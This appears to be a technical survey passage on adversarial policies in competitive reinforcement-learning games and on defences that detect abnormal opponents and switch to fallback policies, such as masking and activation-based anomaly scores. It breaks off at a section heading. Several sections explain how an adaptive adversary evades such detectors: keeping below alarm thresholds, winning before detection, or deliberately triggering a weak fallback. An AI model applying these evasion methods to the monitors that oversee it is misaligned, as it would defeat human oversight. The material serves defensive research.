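# Detecting adversarial opponents and switching to fallback policies in competitive games

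## Adversarial opponents and the idea of detecting them

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Programs trained this way play Go, poker and simulated sports at a high level. Many learned by self-play, which means playing against copies or earlier versions of themselves. Such an agent can beat nearly everyone and still lose to an *adversarial policy*, a way of playing trained specifically to beat that agent. An adversarial policy wins through ordinary moves in the game, without tampering with the agent's sensors or code, and it often appears to play badly. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents that beat simulated humanoid robots without ever standing up.

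The agent under attack is the *victim*, and its policy stays fixed after deployment. A *normal opponent* learned to win the game in the ordinary way. Adversarial policies tend to play strangely, so a defender might hope to notice this during the game and change how the victim plays.

The more obvious remedy is retraining. It usually protects the victim from the adversary it trained against, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that new adversaries beat every defended Go program they tested. One of these adversaries used only 8% as much computing as the defence. Retraining can also damage ordinary play. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports this for StarCraft II agents. Retraining also defeats the purpose of validating a system and then freezing it. It may still be viable, since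 Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, train towards an equilibrium and claim a proven minimum for the agent's results against any adversarial policy in a two-player game.

### Policies, best responses and exploitability

A two-player Markov game has a set of states, a transition function, and, for each player, a set of actions and a reward function. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$ gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to $s'$ when the players choose actions $a_1$ and $a_2$. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. A *policy* $\pi$ maps what a player observes to probabilities over its actions.

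Write $v(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for the first player's expected total reward when the two policies meet. The *best response* to $\pi_1$ is the opposing policy that pushes this number as low as it will go. The *value of the game* is what the first player can guarantee against the worst opponent:

$$v^* = \max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} v(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \min_{\pi_2} \max_{\pi_1} v(\pi_1, \pi_2)$$

An *equilibrium strategy* secures at least $v^*$ no matter who sits on the other side. Any other policy can fall short of it, and its *exploitability* is the shortfall against its best response:

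$$\delta(\pi_1) = v^* - \min_{\pi_2} v(\pi_1, \pi_2)$$

All of this can be worked out by hand for rock-paper-scissors. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, playing each move a third of the time averages 0 against any opponent, so the value of the game is 0 and this is the equilibrium strategy. Against a player who throws scissors 60% of the time and the other two moves 20% each, the best response is to throw rock every time. Rock wins 60% of the rounds and loses 20%, so the player's exploitability is 0.4 per round. A player who always throws rock has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible.

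A safe policy, however, wins less against predictable opponents. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 1,000-round matches among 43 programs from old programming contests. The best program averaged 288 points per match across that pool by predicting its opponents. Random play, the equilibrium strategy, averages 0 against any opponent. A designer who always plays the equilibrium gives up those 288 points per match, which is the main reason to hold the safe policy in reserve rather than use it from the start.

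Exploitability is also a coarse measure. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, point out that a strong chess program with one losing line and a program that always resigns have the same exploitability, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. They suggest also looking at how much training an opponent needs to find the win. By that measure, a defence that leaves the agent beatable is still useful if it makes the attack take a hundred times as much training.

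### Why a fixed victim is easy to attack

Finding a best response in a game sounds like a hard two-sided problem. It stops being two-sided once the victim's policy is frozen. Let the victim follow $\pi_v$ and let the attacker choose action $a$. Averaging over the victim's possible actions $a_v$ gives

$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{a_v} \pi_v(a_v \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, a_v)$$

and the same averaging works for the reward. The victim no longer appears as a player. It has become part of the environment, on a par with gravity or the friction of the floor, and what remains is a Markov decision process, the standard single-player problem that reinforcement learning was built to solve. The attacker needs no access to the victim's weights, only the chance to play it many times. Gleave and colleagues trained their adversaries for less than 3% of the time steps that had gone into the victims.

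In the rock-paper-scissors pool, Lanctot and colleagues found that programs lost an average of 316 points per match to their worst opponents among the other programs. When they trained learning agents to target each program separately, the average loss rose to 420. A program's record against existing opponents, even varied ones, understates how much it can lose to an opponent trained against it.

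Self-play gives less protection against adversarial opponents than one might expect, because an agent trains against opponents that share its habits and blind spots, so some positions rarely come up. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this explains the vulnerability of Go programs, which persisted after a change of network architecture.

### The parts of a detect-and-fallback defence

This kind of defence needs a signal, a decision rule, a time to switch and a fallback policy. The signal and decision rule make up the *detector*.

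Detectors can use several kinds of signal. Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion (2023), in *Know Your Enemy*, feed a classifier either the victim's observations or its *activations*, the outputs of the units inside its neural network. Kazari, Shereen and Dán, in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study teams rather than opponents, but their signal also applies to opponents. A network predicts how another agent will act, and the prediction is used to score how normal that agent's behaviour is. The method in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) uses a running error for the policy the agent assumes its opponent is following. Older methods monitor the reward, which is little use in a game that gives a reward only at the end.

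As a toy example of the remaining parts of a defence, suppose an agent always plays rock in a 1,000-round match. Its detector checks the opponent's last ten moves and raises an alarm once seven of them are paper. The agent then plays at random for the rest of the match. Without this defence, an opponent that always plays paper would win 1,000 points. With it, the opponent wins seven points before the switch and averages zero points per round afterwards.

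A normal opponent who moves at random will play paper seven or more times in a given run of ten about 2% of the time. A match contains a hundred separate runs of ten, so a threshold of seven causes a *false alarm* in well over four out of five matches. Raising the threshold to nine lowers this to at most a fifth of matches, but it also lengthens the *detection delay*, the number of steps played before the alarm, from seven to nine against an opponent who always plays paper.

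False alarms matter because the fallback is usually a weaker policy than the one it replaces. Say a share $q$ of opponents is adversarial, the detector catches a share $d$ of those, and it flags a share $f$ of the normal ones. If a correct alarm gains $g$ and a false one costs $c$, the defence pays for itself on average when

$$q\,d\,g > (1-q)\,f\,c$$

If one opponent in a hundred is adversarial, the detection rate is 90%, and the gain and loss are equal, $f$ has to stay below roughly 0.9%. This calculation holds $q$ and $d$ fixed, but an attacker who knows the detector can change both.

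Three fallbacks recur in this field:

- *Masking* replaces the victim's observation of its opponent with a fixed value, for instance a typical starting position. An opponent that wins by being seen in odd poses loses its influence. The victim also goes blind to normal opponents, and plays them worse.
- A fixed conservative policy gives up the chance of large wins in exchange for smaller losses. Unless it comes with a proof, its safety is only as good as the opponents its designers tried.
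- Equilibrium play does come with a proof, since it secures the value of the game. A related literature on safe exploitation, which includes Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, tries to profit from weak opponents while keeping that same guarantee. Large games rule out computing the equilibrium exactly: no-limit poker for two players has around $10^{160}$ decision points, so in practice the fallback is an approximation with some exploitability of its own.

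### The defended agent is another fixed victim

Adding a detector changes what the agent does, so the adversary that beat the old agent may well fail against the new one. But the original policy, detector and fallback together are also a fixed policy. The only new element is memory, since the agent's next action now depends on the opponent's earlier actions.

An attacker can still exploit an agent that remembers past moves. One program in the rock-paper-scissors pool always plays the move that beats its opponent's previous one. It follows no fixed sequence, but an opponent that remembers its own last move can predict the program's next move exactly and win every round after the first.

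Zhu and Lin (2025) prove more generally, in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, that a player needs at most $K$ steps of memory, and no randomness, to respond optimally to opponents whose actions depend only on the current state and at most the last $K$ steps of play. Against such opponents, each game state combined with the recent history counts as one state of a larger single-player problem. A lemma in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and shows that even a player with unlimited memory could do no better.

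The larger problem can involve a huge number of possible histories, about 3.5 billion for ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors. But the attacker only has to track what the defence tracks. Against the toy detector, that is which of the last ten moves were paper (1,024 combinations) and whether the alarm has gone off (one more bit).

A defender can make the attack harder in a few ways. If the detector reads the victim's activations, the attacker can't see the alarm score directly and must infer it from the course of play. The attacker's problem is still single-player, but with hidden information. The defender could also pick one of several detectors at random before each match. Zhu and Lin show that the exact best response to such a mixture is hard to compute and may need more memory than any of the strategies in it. This makes a perfect attack difficult, though an attacker rarely needs one. Tseng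 and colleagues also mention defences that update the victim while the adversary is still learning. These break the assumption that the victim is frozen, unless an attacker copies the learning rule along with the agent and trains against both.

So a test against the original adversary shows very little, because it covers only one opponent, which wasn't trained to beat the defended agent. A more informative test uses an *adaptive adversary*, which trains against the whole defended agent, including its detector and fallback. A win by this adversary proves that the defended agent has a weakness, but a loss doesn't prove that it has none, because longer training or a better algorithm might have found one.

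### Three routes for an adaptive adversary

Let $\tau$ be the step at which the agent switches to its fallback, with $\tau$ beyond the end of the game if the alarm never sounds. If $r_t$ is the adversary's reward at step $t$, its expected total splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t < \tau} r_t\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge \tau} r_t\Big]$$

The adversary earns the first part against the original policy and the second against the fallback. It can make the total large in three ways.

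The adversary can avoid triggering the alarm, so that the original policy stays in place. Against the toy detector with its threshold of seven, the adversary plays six papers, then four rocks, and repeats. Every run of ten contains exactly six papers, so the alarm never sounds and the adversary collects 600 points out of 1,000. With the threshold at nine, it can play eight papers in ten and collect 800. Raising the threshold therefore prevents most false alarms against normal opponents but lets the adversary score another 200 points. How well this strategy works in a richer game depends on whether the adversary has to behave strangely to win. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, trained adversaries to stay close to normal play so that they would be harder to detect.

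An adversary can win before the detector reacts. Losing seven points before detection matters little in a match of 1,000 rounds, but in a match to five wins, the adversary has already won by then. Detection can also come too late to help a robot that has fallen over or save a Go group. Even an equilibrium fallback guarantees only the value of the game from the position in which it takes over, and that position may already be lost.

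An adversary can also trigger the alarm deliberately and beat the fallback. Suppose the toy agent's fallback is not random play but scissors, the natural answer to an opponent who keeps playing paper. The adversary plays paper seven times to set off the alarm, then plays rock for the remaining 993 rounds. It wins all 1,000 points, as many as it would have won with no defence. Masking is open to a similar attack, because an opponent could behave oddly until the victim stops observing it, then get up and play properly. Random play prevents this in the toy game, and an exact equilibrium strategy prevents it in any two-player zero-sum game, though the adversary keeps whatever it gained before the switch.

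An adaptive adversary can also combine these routes, and ordinary reinforcement learning will find the combination even with no information that a detector exists. For each defence in the cases that follow, the questions are whether it blocks all three routes and whether anyone trained an opponent to test that.

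## Hiding the opponent from the victim in simulated robot games

Masking, which means hiding the opponent from the victim, began as a diagnostic test. Gleave and colleagues had trained adversaries that beat humanoid robots while lying on the floor, and they wanted to know whether these adversaries won by getting in the victim's way or by being seen. When they masked the adversary and reran the games, a victim that had lost most of its games won nearly all of them. Masking is therefore a candidate for a fallback policy, and in the same experiment they measured how much it hurt the victim's play against normal opponents.

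### The games and the attack

The games run in MuJoCo, a program that simulates the physics of jointed bodies. Bansal and colleagues at OpenAI built them in 2017, and Gleave and colleagues used four:

- In *You Shall Not Pass*, two humanoid robots start face to face. The runner wins by reaching the finish line, and the blocker wins if the runner doesn't get there.
- *Kick and Defend* is a penalty shootout. The kicker wins if the ball goes between the posts. Otherwise the goalie wins, provided it has stayed near the goal.
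- In *Sumo Humans*, two humanoids meet in a round arena, and a player wins by staying on its feet after the other has fallen.
- *Sumo Ants* is the same contest between four-legged robots.

At every time step, each robot observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. Masking changes only the observed positions of the opponent's joints.

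The victims were policies that Bansal and colleagues had already trained and released. They had learned by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. There were three victims for Kick and Defend, three for Sumo Humans, four for Sumo Ants, and only one for You Shall Not Pass. The clearest masking result comes from that last game, so it is based on a single trained runner.

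Gleave and colleagues kept each victim's policy fixed and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. They used Proximal Policy Optimization, the standard algorithm also used to train the victims. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw, so the reward did not encourage strange behaviour. The researchers trained five adversaries per victim from different random seeds and kept the best.

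### Winning from the floor

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary drops to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up. It still wins 86% of its games against the runner, while the normal blocker wins 47%. The adversarial goalie in Kick and Defend also stays on the ground. Gleave and colleagues report in their slides that it wins 93% of its games, against 80% for a normal goalie. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) reports that the adversary never touches the victim in either game.

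This approach fails in Sumo Humans, where a player that falls over loses at once. The adversary instead kneels in a stable position in the centre of the arena. The first victim falls over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against the other two victims, the adversary wins only 62% and 45% of games, which is worse than the best normal opponents. To make such wins possible, Gleave and colleagues also had to count it as a loss if a player fell before its opponent touched it, which Bansal and colleagues had scored as a draw.

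The runner in You Shall Not Pass copes with unfamiliar opponents in general and loses only to particular movements that the adversary's training found. Gleave and colleagues tested this by matching the victims with one opponent that moved at random and another that exerted no force. Both won less than 1% of their games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo. The evidence from Kick and Defend is weaker, because these two opponents won 30% to 50% of the time there, so the kicker often fails to score even when the goalie hasn't been trained to exploit it.

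### Freezing the opponent's position

To build a masked victim, Gleave and colleagues left the neural network alone and changed one part of its input. If $o_{\text{self}}$ is what the robot observes about its own body and $o_{\text{opp}}$ is what it observes about its opponent, the masked policy is

$$\pi_{\text{mask}}(a \mid o_{\text{self}}, o_{\text{opp}}) = \pi_v(a \mid o_{\text{self}}, c)$$

where $c$ is a fixed set of joint positions taken from a typical start of the game. As far as the masked runner can tell, the blocker is standing where blockers usually start and never moves. A typical starting position is a better choice than a row of zeros, because the network met similar values many times during training.

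They then tested the masked runner against the same two blockers. The table shows the share of You Shall Not Pass games each blocker won.

| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the masked runner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 games, so sampling error is about three percentage points at most.

An independent replication, *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found nearly the same pattern in this game. Its masked runner won 99.4% of games against the adversary, 98.8% against the randomly moving blocker and 98.8% against the motionless one. Once the runner couldn't see the adversary, it was no more of an obstacle than the motionless blocker. This is strong evidence that the adversary had been winning by influencing what the runner saw.

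The results also form a cycle. The normal runner narrowly beats the normal blocker, the normal blocker beats the masked runner, the masked runner beats the adversary, and the adversary beats the normal runner. Gleave compares this to rock-paper-scissors and finds it surprising, since professional footballers and sumo wrestlers reliably beat amateurs. Self-play works best in games where a policy that beats strong opponents also beats weak ones. He suggests the cycle may explain why self-play left these victims vulnerable to attack.

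### Why seeing less can help

It is odd that a player should gain from being blindfolded. Gleave and colleagues contrast the victim with an ideal Bayesian agent, which updates its beliefs correctly on everything it observes and then picks the action with the highest expected payoff. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free information never lowers such an agent's expected payoff. If $u(a, \theta)$ is the payoff of action $a$ when the unknown facts are $\theta$, and $o$ is an observation the agent could make before acting, then

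$$\mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,\theta) \mid o\big]\Big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,\theta)\big]$$

The left side is the expected payoff from looking first, and the right side is the payoff from acting without looking. Looking can't be worse on average, since the agent can ignore what it sees and take the action it would have taken otherwise.

The runner's network has no such option. Self-play taught it how to respond to the poses that blockers usually strike, and its responses to other poses are untrained. Consistent with this, Gleave and colleagues found that the adversary produces activations in the network unlike those in normal games. Good's result also concerns only the payoff the agent expects given its own beliefs, so even a Bayesian agent could do badly after looking if it had wrongly ruled out adversaries.

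If the damage comes through the victim's observations, a victim should be easier to attack when its opponent controls more of them. Gleave and colleagues tested this by comparing the humanoid and ant versions of the sumo game. The opponent's joint positions make up 24 numbers in a humanoid's observation and 15 in an ant's. Adversaries won about 87%, 63% and 44% of games against the three humanoid victims, but never more than 12% against the ants. The replicators saw the same contrast. Their adversaries won 70%, 12% and 36% of games against the humanoids and failed against every ant.

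But two kinds of robot are weak evidence for a general rule. A four-legged robot is also harder to topple than a two-legged one, so the ants might have resisted the attack even if they had observed 24 dimensions of the opponent. If the number of dimensions does matter, a defender could try a partial mask that shows the opponent's location but hides its limbs. This would leave an adversary fewer dimensions to manipulate and still help the runner avoid a blocker in its path.

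### When permanent masking pays

Masking cuts the adversary's win rate from 86% to 1%, a gain of 85 points for the runner. It raises the normal blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%, a cost of 31 points. A runner that is always masked treats every opponent as an adversary, so its detection rate and its false alarm rate are both 100%. If a share $q$ of opponents is adversarial, permanent masking pays on average when

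$$85\,q > 31\,(1-q), \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{31}{116} \approx 27\%$$

The replication gives a similar answer. Its text and results table differ slightly on how well the runner did, so the break-even point is 31% going by the text and 26% going by the table.

Few agents are likely to face an adversary in more than a quarter of their games, and Gleave rejects complete blinding because it hurts play against normal opponents. Masking is easier to justify if a detector turns it on only when the opponent looks abnormal. Suppose one opponent in a hundred is adversarial and the detector catches 90% of them. Masking then helps on balance as long as the detector flags fewer than about 2.5% of normal opponents. This assumes that the detector flags the adversary at the start of the game, before the runner has fallen over.

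Instead of using a detector, the runner could decide at random before each game whether to mask. If it masks in 34% of games, the normal blocker and the adversary each win about 57%, which is up 10 points for the normal blocker and down 29 for the adversary. This is the runner's equilibrium strategy in a small game where it chooses whether to mask and the attacker chooses between these two blockers. A real attacker has more options, such as training a new blocker against the mixture.

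### Where masking failed

Gleave and colleagues describe a similar trend in the other games, but say it is clearest in You Shall Not Pass. The replicators could not reproduce it in those other games. The next table shows the share of games that each victim won in the replication, against the adversary trained to beat it and against a normal opponent. Draws count as games the victim didn't win.

| Victim | Adversary, no mask | Adversary, masked | Normal opponent, no mask | Normal opponent, masked |
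| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runner | 30.1% | 99.4% | 48.9% | 25.1% |
| Kicker 1 | 38.4% | 37.5% | 58.1% | 4.2% |
| Kicker 2 | 33.0% | 2.3% | 33.4% | 27.5% |
| Kicker 3 | 17.8% | 0.4% | 39.0% | 32.5% |
| Sumo humanoid 1 | 37.4% | 16.8% | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| Sumo humanoid 2 | 59.8% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 10.0% |
| Sumo humanoid 3 | 28.7% | 17.7% | 32.2% | 6.0% |

Masking helped only the runner. Every other victim did worse against its own adversary with the mask than without it, though the difference for the first kicker was tiny. The masked kickers rarely scored even against a motionless goalie. The first kicker's success rate in that test fell from 60.4% to 0.5%. A motionless goalie cannot trick a kicker, so the mask itself must have spoiled the kick.

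In *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the replicators blame the fact that observations in the other games include the opponent's position relative to the victim. If a kicker runs forward and the relative position stays frozen, the goalie appears to move forward at the same speed. The network was probably never trained on anything like this. According to the replicators, Gleave and colleagues avoided the problem by updating the relative position as the victim moved, so that the imaginary opponent stayed in one place.

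The replicators left that update out because they considered it implausible for a black-box environment. This objection seems weaker for a defence than for an outside experiment, since a defender controls the victim's software and can usually track the victim's own movement. Still, their results show that masking can be fragile. It replaces true information with false information that the victim's policy has to be able to handle, and a defender would need to test whether it can separately for each game.

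### An attacker who knows about the mask

Despite the 99% result, the masked runner may still be vulnerable to other adversarial policies. Gleave and colleagues tested the normal and masked runners against the same adversary, which had trained only against the normal one. It had learned to exploit the runner's view of the adversary's body, and masking removed that view. No published experiment appears to have trained an adversary against a permanently masked victim.

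The closest test to hiding the opponent from the victim is in *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022), which hid the victim from the adversary instead. Its method gives the adversary an imitator, a network that learns to predict what the victim will do. After training, the researchers set the adversary's observations of the victim to zero, and the adversary still outperformed blinded adversaries from earlier methods. The victim could see normally throughout, so the result doesn't show how a masked victim would perform.

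The existing figures give a lower bound on how often an adaptive adversary could win You Shall Not Pass. An attacker can copy the normal blocker, which already wins 78% of games against the masked runner despite never having trained against the mask. The best response to the masked runner must win at least that often, and training against the mask could well produce a better policy.

Against an attacker who adapts, masking improves the runner's worst known result by at most eight points, from 86% losses to 78%, and it still makes results against normal opponents 31 points worse. Adversaries would have to make up about 80% of all opponents for permanent masking to break even. The 86% figure is only the highest loss rate found in a limited search. If some other adversary could beat the unmasked runner every time, masking might reduce losses by up to 22 points, but adversaries would still have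 to make up at least 58% of opponents for it to break even.

A retraining experiment suggests how a new adversary might win. Gleave and his colleagues retrained the runner for 20 million steps, with half of its games against the adversary and half against a normal opponent. According to the slides, the retrained runner beat the original adversary in 89% of games. They then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, which it beat in 88% of games. The new adversary tripped the runner up instead of flailing on the ground. It also won 76% of its games against the original runner, which it had never played before.

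Masking doesn't prevent tripping, which works through physical contact. A masked runner can't see a leg in its path, so it can't step around it. Its network also still receives the contact forces on its own joints, which the mask doesn't hide. An adversary trained against a masked runner would therefore have an incentive to get up and use its body, much as a normal blocker does.

Masking would make some attacks harder to train. In *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Guo and colleagues developed an attack that estimates how strongly the victim's network responds to the adversary at each time step. The adversary gets extra reward for changing the victim's action when that response is strongest. In MuJoCo games this attack won 60% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the original method, and it reached a 50% win rate after 11 million training iterations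 instead of 20 million. The extra reward would help little against a masked victim, since the adversary's pose would no longer affect what the victim does. But the adversary would still get the ordinary reward for winning, which was enough to train every adversary in the original experiments.

### Attacks from a third party

Masking also assumes that the defender knows which agent to hide. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Peng and colleagues trained attackers that control neutral agents instead of the victim's opponent. Neutral agents share the environment but have no part in the victim's task. In the video game StarCraft II, for example, the victim's soldiers fight an army run by the game's built-in program while the attacker's neutral soldiers move around the same map.

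The attacker can't see the victim's rewards or the full state of the game, so Peng and colleagues rewarded the neutral agents for damaging the victim's units and delaying its task, which tend to make the victim fail. They trained a second network to estimate how much each step contributed, using only the neutral agents' observations and the game's final result.

With one soldier on each side, the victim's win rate fell from 100% to 4%. With eight on each side, it fell from 95% to 8%, and in a battle between larger mixed forces it fell from 96% to 0%. The attack also worked in a driving simulator, where the neutral agents were other cars. The victims' success rate fell from 100% to 12% on a highway and from 72% to 28% at an intersection.

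Peng and colleagues did not test masking, so it is hard to know how much of the attack works through what the victim sees. Masking the enemy army would not block that part, because the neutral soldiers would still be visible. The neutral agents may also win by physically getting in the way, which no mask would stop. A defender could hide the neutral agents too, but on a road this would mean hiding other cars, including those the victim has to avoid.

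## Measuring unusual activations inside the victim's network

Masking can help the runner in You Shall Not Pass, but only if it is turned on against the right opponents. A defender could train a detector on recorded attacks, though the next adversary may behave differently. Anomaly detection needs no examples of attacks because it learns a model of normal play and flags whatever is improbable under that model.

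Gleave and colleagues took the first steps towards such a detector in 2019. They recorded the victim's activations, fitted a statistical model to those from normal play, and measured how well the activations from play against other opponents fit that model. They wanted to explain why the attacks worked, so they compared averages and did not build a detector.

### Modelling normal activations

Each victim's network has two recorded layers of 64 units, so every time step yields 128 numbers. Gleave and colleagues recorded 20,000 time steps against each opponent, using the first victim in each game. They fitted a *Gaussian mixture* to activations from play against one normal opponent, and held back other data from the same pairing to validate the fit.

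A Gaussian mixture describes a cloud of points as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters. If $h$ is the list of activations, $d = 128$ is its length and $K$ is the number of clusters, the density at $h$ is

$$p(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{w_k}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^d\,|\Sigma_k|}} \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1} (h-\mu_k)\Big)$$

The weight $w_k$ is the share of the data in cluster $k$, and $\mu_k$ is the cluster's centre. The covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ describes how much each unit varies within the cluster and which units rise and fall together. The score of a time step is the log-likelihood of its activations, $\log p(h)$, and a low score means they are unlike those in normal play.

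The product inside the exponential, without the factor of one half, is the squared *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures distance relative to normal variation. Suppose two units each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. If both are 1 above average, the squared distance is about 1.05. If one is 1 above and the other 1 below, it is 20, because these two units rarely deviate in opposite directions. A detector that checked each unit separately would flag neither case.

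Gleave and colleagues tried 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 clusters, with and without correlations between units. They compared the fits by the likelihood of the held-back data and by the Bayesian Information Criterion, which penalises a model for each extra parameter. Twenty clusters with correlations did best for most victims and second best for the rest. This model has about 168,000 parameters and, on average, no more than 1,000 time steps per cluster. Testing on held-back data guards against overfitting to particular time steps, but it can't show whether the model has overfitted to one opponent.

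### Adversaries, random players and unfamiliar opponents

The adversaries produced the least likely activations, and opponents that moved at random produced only slightly more likely ones. Activations from normal opponents that were not in the model's training data were almost as likely as the held-out data, except in Sumo Humans, where they were as unlikely as those from random play.

That exception would cause false alarms, because the unfamiliar wrestlers were trained by ordinary self-play and a threshold that flagged the random opponent would have flagged them too. A stricter threshold would have to fall in the narrow gap between the random opponent and the adversary. Fitting the mixture to activations from games against many normal opponents might help, but the broader definition of normal could also let some adversaries through.

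The better results in the other games are also inconclusive. Bansal and colleagues released only one trained blocker for You Shall Not Pass, the one game where masking clearly works, so false alarms on unfamiliar normal blockers couldn't be measured there. In Kick and Defend, unfamiliar goalies looked normal, but masking made the kickers worse in the replication, so a good detector would still need a different fallback.

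The averages may also include many time steps from after the attack had succeeded, when an alarm is useless. The victim's network receives the positions of the victim's joints, so a runner lying on the ground probably has unusual activations whatever its opponent is doing. These late time steps can't be the whole explanation, though, because activations were also unusual against random opponents, which the victims in You Shall Not Pass and sumo almost always beat.

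### What the t-SNE plots can't prove

Gleave and colleagues also plotted the activations from 5,000 time steps per opponent using t-SNE, an algorithm designed to place high-dimensional points on a flat map while keeping neighbours together. On the second kicker's map, the activations against the adversary, the random goalie and a normal goalie occupied clearly separate regions. They were most scattered against the adversary and least scattered against the normal goalie.

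t-SNE can misrepresent the gaps and scatter in these plots. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that the same map can come from groups that are strongly separated or barely separated at all. This is possible because adding a constant to all the squared distances does not affect the algorithm. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between points in the same group and 4 between points in different groups, so points in different groups are twice as far apart. Adding 100 turns these into 101 and 104. Points in different groups are now only 1.5% further apart, yet t-SNE can produce the same map.

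t-SNE can also hide outliers. Bergam and colleagues prove that it can't show one point as far from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often landed inside ordinary clusters. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) describes high-dimensional data for which the best t-SNE map puts essentially every point in the same place.

The map also depends on a setting called perplexity, which sets roughly how many neighbours count for each point. Gleave and colleagues tried eight values and chose 250 because it gave the clearest picture. That choice is reasonable for an illustration, but it makes the map weak evidence of separation. The likelihoods are better evidence because they use all 128 numbers. They are also more practical for a detector, because t-SNE arranges all its points jointly and has no rule for placing a new one during a game.

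### Unusual opponents can be harmless

A low likelihood means that the victim's network is in an unfamiliar state, but not necessarily that the victim is about to lose. The random opponents had activation scores close to the adversaries', but they almost never won in You Shall Not Pass or sumo. A detector based on this score would flag some of the weakest opponents the victim could meet.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the fallback. Masking barely hurts the runner against a random blocker, but a masked kicker rarely scores even against a motionless goalie, so a false alarm would usually lose it the game. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) makes a related point about agents that plan from images: a large distance from familiar states doesn't indicate which action to change, or in which direction.

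Harmful behaviour may be easier to detect than failed attempts at harm. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) scores robots in a team by how probable their movements are. For one type of hostile robot, the detection rate rose from 88.3% to 96.1% when the evaluation excluded robots that had failed to do any damage.

An opponent might also do harm without causing unusual activations. The 2019 adversaries weren't trained to keep the victim's activations ordinary, and adversaries that were might not get such low scores.

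### From a score to an alarm

A difference between averages over 20,000 time steps is weak evidence of how well a detector can judge a single step. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, and the adversary lowered the average by only a twentieth of a standard deviation, the difference would be about five times its standard error and so look conclusive. But a detector that compared the scores from one step against each opponent would pick out the adversary only 51% of the time. The real difference may be much larger, but Gleave and colleagues didn't report how much the individual scores overlapped.

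A defender can set a threshold using scores from normal play alone. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a cautious method that takes the most abnormal score from each of a set of successful runs. Suppose a defender records 39 normal games this way and sets the threshold at the highest of the 39 scores. A new game of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 40, so its chance of triggering a false alarm is at most 1 in 40 (2.5%). This is roughly the highest false alarm rate at which masking would still be worthwhile when one opponent in a hundred is adversarial.

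The guarantee applies only to new games of the same kind as the recorded ones. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which uses a similar method, states that the bound holds only if there is no shift between the recorded runs and the new one. A normal opponent who is not in the recorded games introduces such a shift, and the wrestlers in Sumo Humans show how large it can be. The defender needs to record games against many different opponents and measure the false alarm rate on opponents left out of the fitting.

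A detector also needs a rule for combining time steps, since even a small false alarm rate per step adds up over a long game. There are several ways to pool the scores:

- *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), which monitors the activations of language-model agents, scores a run by its most abnormal step and sets the threshold from the scores of trusted runs. This reacts quickly, and the threshold already allows for one bad step in an otherwise normal run.
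- An average over the whole run is steadier but easier to dilute. In *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems*, one hostile robot triggered the alarm early on, then made enough normal movements to bring its average back within the accepted range.
- A cumulative sum, one of the detectors that Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compare, adds up how far each score exceeds its normal average plus some slack, and never falls below zero. It suits sustained changes better than brief ones.

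In *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, Saxena and Scheinker (2026) use a score of this kind to trigger a fallback in a simulated particle accelerator. A learned controller sets 22 magnets until the beam's Mahalanobis distance from familiar beams crosses a threshold, and then a slower controller that needs no training takes over. The distance comes from a separate network trained on beam profiles, so it doesn't measure the controller's own activations. When one magnet moved out of place, the distance rose from roughly 2–4 to 5–6. They treat the threshold as a setting to calibrate for each system.

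### How well such detectors perform

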